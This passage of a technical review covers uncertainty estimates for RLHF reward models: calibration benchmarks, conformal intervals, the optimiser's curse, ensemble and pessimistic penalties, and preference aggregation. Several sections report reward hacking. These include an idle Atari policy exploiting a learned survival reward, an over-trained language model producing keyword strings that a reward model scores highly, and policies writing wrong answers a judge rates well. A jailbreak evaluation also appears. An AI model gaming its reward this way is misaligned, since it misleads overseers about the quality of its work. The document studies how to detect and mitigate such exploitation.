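Here lₘ is the average lower bound in bin m and fₘ is how often people made the choice in question. Suppose 100 predictions have an average lower bound of 0.6 and people make that choice 55 times, while another 100 have an average lower bound of 0.3 and people make that choice 70 times. The first bin contributes 0.05 × ½ and the second contributes nothing, so the EBCE is 0.025. Upper bounds give the same result because every pair enters in both orders.

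EBCE counts only lower bounds that are too high and upper bounds that are too low, so a model that outputs bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair has a perfect score. Its intervals give no information about anyone's preferences, so a test also has to measure sharpness. The ranking score does this roughly, by giving such a model a zero.

At the other extreme, if the intervals have zero width, the EBCE is half the ordinary calibration error (ECE), because each overestimate in one order of a pair is an underestimate in the other. RewardUQ considered only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, then picked the setting with the highest ranking score. A model with zero-width intervals would meet both limits if its ECE were 0.02 or lower.

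### What the comparison found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback.

The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. These did worse than the adapters and dropout, which involve fine-tuning the language model, when they started from an ordinary Qwen 3 model, but improved considerably when they started from a Skywork model. RewardUQ suggests that earlier studies, most of which used general-purpose models, would have benefited from the same change.

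The Skywork models had already been trained on about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, so the benefit may come mostly from the extra preference data. The intervals don't include uncertainty from that earlier training, because the heads treat the frozen features as given. All the base models also belong to the Qwen 3 family, so the benchmark can't reveal mistakes that come from Qwen's pretraining. Christian and colleagues found differences between Llama and Gemma that came from pretraining.

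Ranking scores rose more slowly as models grew, and RewardUQ attributes this to overconfidence in larger models. The number of confident right predictions rose faster than the number of confident wrong ones fell. For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while confident errors fall from 8 to 6 per 100 pairs, the share of errors that are confident rises from 40% to 60%. Small models mostly gave probabilities near one half, but their stronger predictions were also slightly overconfident.

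The calibration errors were low. For the base models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. According to the project page, ECE stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04 in all configurations. *RewardUQ* itself reports only that errors typically stayed below these limits, and it notes that EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

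An EBCE below 0.01 is good evidence that the intervals have a useful width, but only if the model's ECE is well above 0.02. An EBCE of 0.04 is weak evidence in any case, because a model with an ECE of 0.08 would reach it with zero-width intervals.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

Nobody observes the true reward of a response, so *RewardUQ* can't test how often the intervals contain it. The EBCE doesn't test coverage of the true choice probabilities either. Suppose a bin has an average lower bound of 0.6, and the true probability is 0.9 for half of its pairs and 0.4 for the rest. The average probability, 0.65, is above the bound, so the bin contributes no error, even though the bound is too high for half of the pairs.

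Checking whether two intervals overlap also ignores the correlation between the rewards, which can be very strong for the Bayesian head. Two responses to the same prompt probably share whatever the prompt contributes to their embeddings. That part cancels from every comparison, like the rent in the letting agency's pairs, so its weight stays uncertain. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 1) and (0, 1), where the second number comes from the prompt, and the weights have posterior precisions of 100 and 0.1. Each reward then has a standard deviation of 3.16, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.1. If the rewards differ by 1, the winner is practically certain, yet the benchmark would count the prediction as unconfident. Users of the *RewardUQ* software face the same problem, because its models return only a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each response. Computing an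 interval for the difference requires the rewards from the individual heads or the covariance of the weights.

The methods are also hard to compare because their interval widths use different multiples. RewardUQ sets β to 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. For a Gaussian posterior, these multiples give 95% and 38% credible intervals. The Bayesian head's lead might shrink or grow with another multiple. Plotting confident right predictions against confident wrong ones over a range of multiples would remove this dependence.

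One reason for the small multiple may be that the published formulas give the Bayesian head two different priors. The fit adds a penalty with strength λ to the average loss over n comparisons, which implies a prior precision of n·λ, but the interval formula uses λ. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the precisions are 620 and 0.01, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.04 and 10. If the code follows the formulas, the intervals are far too wide in directions that the comparisons leave undetermined, such as the direction for the prompt.

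To separate the quality of the uncertainty from the complications of reinforcement learning, *RewardUQ* does not train a language model against any of these rewards. The benchmark therefore can't show whether avoiding uncertain rewards prevents a language model from exploiting errors in them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes such a method and assumes that a reward's error is bounded by a function of its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* provides no evidence for that assumption, and an error shared by all members of an ensemble violates it.

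### Using the intervals to collect data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *RewardUQ*, used the benchmark's ensemble of small heads to decide which responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and a large language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues then used these comparisons to fine-tune a language model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmark scores between 0 and 1.

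| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest interval for the choice probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Highest upper bound on the choice probability | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best in one random draw, worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |

For fine-tuning, picking the most uncertain pair was worse than picking at random. For reward models, the difference was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double Thompson sampling, with which Dwaracherla and colleagues needed far fewer answers, was worse than random selection for both fine-tuning and reward models. It tends to pick two strong responses, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that a model learns little from such pairs because the responses are too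 similar in quality.

The last two rules use the intervals to look for large differences in quality. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. Picking the responses the judge scored highest and lowest worked nearly as well without intervals, but the judge had to score all 30 responses. None of the rules tested picks the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards while ignoring the intervals, so it's unclear how much the intervals added.

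### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors instead of a posterior. In the simplest version, an analyst sets aside 99 responses with known ratings, computes the model's error on each, and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.8, the interval for a new response is the predicted rating ±0.8. If the new response is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 are equally probable, its error is equally likely to have any rank. The interval therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the new response's rating. This holds even for a bad model, although its intervals will be wide.

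*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses one-sided intervals for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. These intervals give only a lower limit, which is enough when the main danger is overrating a step.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the interval width vary between responses. Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles of the rating. On held-out data, they count how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to contain the observed rating. For new responses, the interval spans a number of gaps set by a high quantile of those counts, so it is wider when the predicted quantiles are farther apart.

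The guarantee applies to observed ratings, not to the underlying reward function. Even with no uncertainty about a response's average rating, a 90% interval has to be about ±1.6 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The interval's width combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a wide interval may mean only that raters disagree.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage, so 90% overall could mean 97.5% on four-fifths of responses and 60% on the rest. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also becomes correct for nearly every individual response as the data grow, but only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones.

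They tested how well the widths pick out accurate predictions, using the mean squared error on the half of the test responses that each method rated most certain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Simple conformal intervals | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
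| Conformal intervals from quantiles | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Simple conformal intervals did only slightly better than a random half on all three datasets, despite their coverage guarantee. The ensemble's errors were 29% to 68% lower than on a random half. Each method makes its own predictions, so the ensemble could simply be more accurate on all responses, though the result looks more encouraging than the weak correlation Gleave and Irving found. Comparing each method's error on its most certain half with its error on the full test set would separate overall accuracy from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The main results don't include that comparison or the intervals' actual coverage.

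### Recalibrating during training

The exchangeability assumption fails when a language model trains on the rewards, because its responses move away from those in the calibration set. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the current responses.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration responses are short, with errors below 0.2, and 20 are long, with errors spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.7. The 90% cutoff is about 0.45. If training raises the share of long responses to 60%, each long response should get a weight of 3 and each short response a weight of 0.5, which raises the cutoff to about 0.62.

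Lee and colleagues use the intervals in a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more probable if its "advantage" is positive and less probable if it is negative. Pan and colleagues also propose using interval widths in such training, but in their method the widths can only shrink an advantage, not change its sign. Lee and colleagues compare the responses in pairs and give less weight to pairs with wide intervals, which can change the sign. In their illustration, three responses have estimated rewards of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, but the second is actually the best. Without this weighting, the second response's advantage would be −0.007 because its estimated reward is slightly below average. The first response has a wide interval, so its comparison with the second counts for less, and the second's advantage becomes +0.0025.

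On reasoning benchmarks, the method's average accuracy was 5.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest competitor that also combined labelled and unlabelled data. On tasks outside the training distribution, it was 7.0% higher. *RewardUQ* lacks policy-training results like these, although they measure the whole training method and not the accuracy of the intervals.

The reweighting assumes that responses with the same summary of the judge's assessment have the same distribution of true rewards before and during training. This assumption fails if the language model learns to write wrong answers that the judge rates highly. The calibration errors all come from responses written before training began, so no weighting of them can reveal the change. An analyst could check for it by obtaining true rewards for 100 responses from the current model. If coverage were still 90%, there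 would be only about a 2% chance that fewer than 84 of the 100 intervals contained the true reward.

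## Choosing the highest-scoring option: intervals under selection

An interval that contains the true reward for 95% of all responses can contain it much less often for the response with the highest predicted reward. A search for the highest score tends to find options that the model overrates, and the harder the search, the larger the overestimate. Recommending products, choosing designs and training language models all involve selecting high-scoring options. *RewardUQ* tested intervals on fixed sets of pairs, so its results are little evidence of how reliable intervals are for options selected by a search.

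### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

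The expected disappointment shrinks only slowly as the options become easier to tell apart. If the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Suppose there are 100 options whose true utilities come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model gets one reading of each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The readings have a variance of 2, and the highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest reading averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. The true utility of that option averages half as much, 1.77.

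With the right prior, the model halves each reading and has a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. With a prior standard deviation of 3, it reduces each reading by only a tenth and has a posterior standard deviation of 0.95. The table compares the 95% intervals under these two priors with intervals computed without a prior.

| Interval | Average centre for the winner | Coverage over all options | Coverage for the winner |
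|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ± 1.96 | 3.55 | 95% | 60% |
| Prior standard deviation of 3 | 3.19 | 96% | 72% |
| Prior standard deviation of 1 | 1.77 | 95% | 95% |

If the prior is correct, selecting the highest-scoring option does not make its posterior interval less reliable. The posterior is already conditioned on that option's reading, and because the options' utilities are independent, learning that the reading was the highest adds no information about its utility.

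With the wrong prior, a test over all options would not reveal a problem, because the intervals are wide enough to make up for the missing shrinkage near the middle of the range. They are too narrow to do so at the top, where coverage for the highest-scoring option falls from about 90% with 10 options to about half with 1,000 and a third with 10,000.

According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of the prior from the data. That would work well in this example, because a prior standard deviation of 3 implies a variance of 10 for the readings, while their actual variance is about 2, and 100 readings are plenty to reveal the mistake. The method is harder to apply to a reward model, because a search may reach responses quite unlike those used to estimate the spread.

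### Bayesian REX: a posterior over rewards for Atari games

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) applied a Bayesian reward model to this kind of search in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns a reward function for an Atari game without access to the score. It learns from 12 ranked demonstrations by partly trained agents, which give 66 pairwise preferences.

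A neural network first learns to turn four consecutive frames into 64 features. Features learned from only 66 preferences might miss something that matters, so Brown and colleagues also train the network on tasks that need no rankings. It must predict the next state, the action taken between two states, and the time separating them, and it must also reconstruct the image.

They then freeze the features and make the reward of a state a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). The return of a whole game is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its steps. The sampler therefore needs only 12 lists of 64 numbers and never has to run the game. At each step, it

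1. adds a little Gaussian noise to the current weights;
2. rescales the result to length 1;
3. computes the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the 66 preferences;
4. moves to the new weights with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the old one, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.

A laptop produced 100,000 draws in about five minutes. An older Bayesian method, which trains an agent for every draw, would have taken more than ten hours to produce a single draw.

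Rescaling the weights to length 1 fixes the unit of reward, as in the two-attribute example. Because Brown and colleagues also set β to 1, the rescaling determines how consistent the rankings should be. For instance, if two games differ in return by 5, the better one should win 99.3% of comparisons.

The rankings may still fit a reward for staying alive almost as well as a reward for playing well. Good players usually survive longer, and a constant reward per step doesn't cancel out when the games being compared differ in length.

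To evaluate a policy (a rule for choosing actions), Brown and colleagues play 100 games with it, average the feature totals, and compute the return under every posterior draw. The fifth percentile of these returns is a lower bound that, under the posterior, the true return exceeds with 95% probability.

Agents trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, they scored about 390 points, while the best demonstration scored 32.

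### Policies that exploit the learned reward

Brown and colleagues also evaluated a policy that never does anything. It survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps in the shooting games Beam Rider and Seaquest, never releases the ball in Breakout, and scores zero in all three. The table compares it with the most advanced of four agents partly trained on the true score and, for Breakout, with an agent trained on the learned reward.

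| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

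In Beam Rider, the lower bound correctly ranks the idle policy last by a wide margin, even though that policy has the highest mean return. The idle policy's states hardly change, so a difference between the draws in the reward for one step repeats at nearly every step and adds up. A difference of 0.01 per step becomes 1,000 over the whole game.

In Seaquest, the lower bound fails completely. Mean return divided by game length is 0.0247 per step for the idle policy and 0.0246 for the partly trained agent, so the learned reward seems to depend mainly on survival. Even at the lower bound, the idle policy gets 0.0084 per step. The draws share the same error, which adds up over a long game.

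In Breakout, the lower bound ranks the idle policy below three of the four partly trained agents, but it ranks the best policy last. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations never reached the upper layers of bricks and so couldn't rule out a reward function that counts only the lower layers. The posterior's uncertainty was justified, but choosing cautiously, by the lower bound, would have meant rejecting a policy that scored 401.

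Adding rankings corrected both errors, but this remedy depends on someone noticing the exploit first. When Brown and colleagues ranked part of an idle game below the Seaquest demonstrations, the idle policy's lower bound fell to −578.2. In Breakout, they added one idle game at the bottom of the ranking and one game by the strong agent at the top, and the bounds changed to −13.5 and 289.1, respectively.

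A comparison in the appendix is a closer example of the optimiser's curse. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the learned reward had a lower bound of 38.1 on its predicted return, higher than the mean prediction of 36.7 for an agent trained on the true score. But the first agent actually scored 649 and the second 2,135. The first agent had learned behaviour that nearly all the draws overrated relative to good play.

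Brown and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five networks, which ranked the idle Seaquest policy last by lower bound among the policies tested. However, an agent trained on the ensemble's reward also scored zero in Seaquest, so ranking one exploit last did not make the reward safe to optimise. Dropout did worse, ranking the idle policy first by lower bound in both Breakout and Seaquest.

### Penalising uncertain responses in best-of-n selection

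The simplest search with a language model is best-of-n selection, in which the model generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, to measure how far this selection moves the output from the original model. The divergence is 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.4 for n = 12,500, so each further increase requires many more responses.

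As the search becomes more intensive, the predicted reward keeps rising, while true quality often rises and then falls. This overoptimisation also happens in reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) gives an extreme example. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, a language model trained too long against a reward model produced a long string of phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this response 7.1, while a stronger judge scored it −0.9.

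Yang and colleagues fine-tune a reward model with low-rank adapters and then fit a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. If g(x) is the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights, and H is the curvature at the best fit, the reward's variance is approximately

s²(x) = g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x)

This is the last-layer formula with the gradient in place of the hidden-unit outputs. Because the adapters change the language model's features, the variance includes some uncertainty about those features. The pretrained weights remain fixed, so they add no uncertainty.

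Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest penalised reward, either r − k·s or r − k·s², where k sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues found that the two penalties worked about equally well, though the variance penalty, k·s², may have worked slightly better when n was small.

One possible reason is the uncertainty that all responses to a prompt share. Suppose this contributes a variance of 10, and two responses add independent variances of 0.1 and 1. With k = 1, the variance penalty separates them by 0.9, however large the shared variance is. The standard-deviation penalty separates them by only 0.14, compared with 0.68 without the shared variance. Shared uncertainty doesn't affect which response is better, so it shouldn't weaken the penalty.

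Yang and colleagues adopted a test used in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, stands in for the human. It supplies the comparisons for training smaller reward models and later scores the responses they select.

The Laplace penalty reduced the overoptimisation that appears as n grows, and the judge scored selections made with it higher than those made with a single best-fit model. Ensembles also did much better than a single model, and adding the Laplace approximation to an ensemble improved results further. In reinforcement learning, the Bayesian reward model reached the highest judge score when training included no other penalty for moving away from the original language model.

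These scores measure the quality of the chosen responses. They don't show how often a chosen response's interval contained its true reward, or how much of the improvement came from differences in interval width between responses.

### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Coste and colleagues used an ensemble of five reward models instead of a Laplace approximation. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random output layers and the order of the training examples. The judge labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

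They compared three scores: the average reward, the lowest reward, and the average minus λ times the variance. The invented rewards below show how the scores differ, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Rewards from five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 | 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 5, 5, 6 | 3.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |
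| c | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.00 | 1 |

Between a and b, the worse response has the higher average, but the better one is higher on the other two scores. If c is available, it is highest on all three.

Coste and colleagues searched through as many as 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using reward models with 44 million parameters. With correct labels, all three scores raised the judge's final rating about 30% above what a single reward model achieved on average. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the improvement was about 75%. Choosing by the average reward led to overoptimisation when labels were reversed, but choosing by the lowest reward or with the variance penalty did not lead to it with either set of labels.

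Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. On their own, the two cautious scores reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, allowed Coste and colleagues to eliminate it. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

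When Coste and colleagues trained on the average reward, the variance among the five models almost tripled with correct labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Training on the average had evidently exploited the models' disagreement by moving towards responses like b.

Eisenstein and colleagues found no such benefit from penalising disagreement, but they chose from far fewer responses, at most 64, and used larger reward models. The errors may also have been of a different kind. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular style of response, so models trained on them are less likely to share a mistake, whereas human annotators who prefer longer summaries bias every model towards length. The 75% gain was therefore obtained with a kind of noise that favours penalising disagreement.

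A full ensemble may not be necessary. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output heads performed about as well in reinforcement learning as three separate models. But the heads share all their features, so their predictions can differ in fewer ways.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Most of these penalties began as rules of thumb. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives them from one formula. It starts with the usual aim of reinforcement learning for language models, which is to maximise expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

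Suppose the reward of a response has a distribution p instead of a single value. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the expected reward low, but pays τ times the divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + τ·KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, with a constant c that keeps the total probability at 1, gives

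r + τ·(log Q(r) + 1 − log p(r)) − c = 0

The solution is Q(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/τ) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(−r/τ) under p. The adversary thus shifts probability towards low rewards. For this Q, the divergence equals −E_Q[r]/τ − log Z. Substituting it into the total cancels E_Q[r] and leaves

r̃ = −τ·log E_p[e^(−r/τ)]

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/τ) is e^(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), so

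r̃ = μ − σ²/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2τ). As τ grows, the exact formula approaches the average reward, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the lowest. Treating the five rewards for response b as equally probable gives these values:

| τ | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −2.44 |

In the last row, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below zero, although the lowest reward any of the models assigned was zero. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the exact version is sensitive to outliers.

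The default proposed by Hahami and colleagues looks far too strong for the experiments it is meant to explain. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in some reinforcement learning runs with a divergence weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. At λ = 50, even response a, on which the five models nearly agree, would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's cost to differ from the weight used in training, but then λ again has to be tuned, and they report no experiments that could settle its value.

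The same paper contains a second derivation, based on Bayesian inference, that gives μ + σ²/(2τ), so uncertainty raises the reward. Pessimism therefore comes from wanting protection against a posterior that may be wrong, not from simply having a posterior.

Hahami and colleagues also note that the penalty is useful only if σ² tracks real epistemic uncertainty. Even at its best, an ensemble of five tracks this uncertainty poorly, because the standard error of its estimated variance is 71% of the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded preferences, such as 0.51 or 0.99, instead of recording only the winner. That may well improve the choice probabilities, but Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's probabilities can be calibrated even when the spread among its members reveals little about its errors.

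### When a penalty improves the choice

If the posterior is exact and the prior is right, maximizing expected utility requires no penalty for uncertainty. The posterior mean already discounts unreliable readings, so a further deduction would sometimes reject the better option. A penalty can help when the model shrinks its estimates too little.

Two options share the true prior from the optimiser's curse example, which has a standard deviation of 1, but are measured with different precision. Option a has a reading of 3 with noise of standard deviation 2, and option b has a reading of 1.5 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

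| Score | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, right prior | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Posterior mean, assumed prior standard deviation of 3 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| The same mean minus one posterior standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.97 |

The model with the wrong prior picks option a, and the penalty corrects the choice because the less reliable reading has the wider interval. If both readings were equally noisy, the penalty would lower both scores by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

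Penalizing width can't correct an error that comes with a narrow interval. The draws in Seaquest consistently rated survival as valuable, and the models in the invented example gave response c similar scores. Errors shared by all members of an ensemble don't widen the interval either. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the ensemble's average reward has an error variance of 0.92, while the variance among its members is only 0.1 for every response. The winner's reward will be about 2.4 too high, and subtracting the members' standard deviation of 0.32 from every response's reward won't change which one wins.

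A penalty can make such errors more likely to be chosen. It lowers the scores of responses the models disagree on, which favors those they agree on, rightly or wrongly. Coste and colleagues' judge preferred the responses chosen with a penalty, which suggests that the models disagreed on most of the large errors in their experiments. But the same judge had supplied the training labels, so the experiments could not include mistakes that human annotators pass on to every model.

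Hahami and colleagues list several newer ways to use pessimism. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned the reward model itself to be pessimistic, or built pessimism into the language model's training objective. A 2026 method sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model for judgement. This is gentler than penalizing a wide interval, because a case like the strong Breakout agent would be reviewed instead of rejected.

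An exploit like the one in Seaquest would never reach the second judge, because its interval is too narrow to be flagged. An engineer might find it by also checking a random sample of winners, regardless of interval width. If 5% of the winners were mistakes with narrow intervals, 60 random checks would find at least one 95% of the time.

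## When the model of the chooser is wrong

Checking winners by hand works only if the reviewers agree on what a good response is. Reward models usually learn from many people, and the Bradley–Terry model treats all their answers as noisy reports of a single utility function. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose response A over response B, and 40% always choose B. The best-fitting utility difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Its 95% interval is 0.28 to 0.53 after 1,000 answers and 0.39 to 0.42 after 100,000.

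A utility difference of 0.41 describes an annotator who slightly prefers A and picks B 40% of the time by mistake, but no annotator fits that description. A more flexible network wouldn't help, because each posterior draw is still a single utility function.

### What the posterior converges to

If each annotator answers once, every answer favours A with a probability of 0.6, and the interval has the correct coverage for the log-odds of that probability. Now suppose that 100 annotators answer ten times each and never change their minds. Their 1,000 answers contain no more information than 100 would. The model's 95% interval is still about ±0.13, but the estimate would vary by about ±0.40 between one group of 100 annotators and another, so the interval contains the population's log-odds only 46% of the time.

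Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved a general result of this kind in 2012. If no setting of the parameters describes the choices correctly, the posterior concentrates on the closest one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities. With one parameter and n annotators, the two variances in large samples are

posterior variance = 1 / (n·V)
variance of the estimate across datasets = J / (n·V²)

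V is the average curvature of one annotator's negative log-likelihood, and J is the variance of that function's slope across annotators. In a correct model J equals V, so the posterior variance matches the sampling variance of the estimate. Here V is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 and J is 10² × 0.24 = 24, so the posterior variance is a tenth of what it should be.

An analyst can estimate J from the data and report the second variance instead. That corrects the interval's width but leaves it centred on 0.41. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that guarantees for learned rewards must allow for both misspecification and dependence between answers, because annotators differ and researchers often choose new questions based on earlier answers. The intervals in *RewardUQ* assume the Bradley–Terry model.

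### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. The annotator's identity in the example above is hidden context, and so are random errors and the instructions an annotator was following. In the paper's illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This slightly helps the majority but badly harms the students who need the grants.

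They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each option any utility. Without a penalty on large utilities, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to û(a) to zero gives

Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

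The sums run over all the other options, and p(a, c) is the share of answers that favour a over c. The fitted model therefore reproduces how often each option wins in total, but not necessarily how often it beats each alternative. Options with higher utilities have higher predicted totals, so the ranking by utility matches the ranking by Borda count.

Suppose 60% of people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

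| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The Borda counts are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c, so the model ranks b first even though 60% of people prefer a to b. After 3,000 answers, the 95% interval for u(b) − u(a) is about 0.20 to 0.41, and the posterior probability that b is better is practically 1. The model would rank a first if option c were not in the dataset. The majority could also put a first by claiming to prefer c to b, which would lower b's Borda count to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have such an incentive to misreport their preferences.

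The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Option 0.9 therefore has an average utility of 0.9, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as option 0.4's. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda count.

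If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, the fitted ranking generally agrees with the ranking by average utility. But there is a proof that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons alone.

They then trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

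| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian distributions, mean | Both halves | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian distributions, 1% quantile | Both halves | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distributions, mean | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
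| Categorical distributions, 1% quantile | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the prompts. Its input did not indicate which instruction the annotators had followed.

### A spread that more data cannot reduce

The last four rows of the table come from distributional preference learning, which gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. In the Gaussian version, option a has a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and

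P(a chosen over b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

The categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values.

For the same three options, suppose a has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while b and c have means of 0 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.2. The predicted probabilities are then 0.58 for a over b, 0.62 for a over c, and almost 1 for b over c. These are much closer to the true shares than the standard fit's predictions, and a, the option people disagree about, correctly has the widest distribution.

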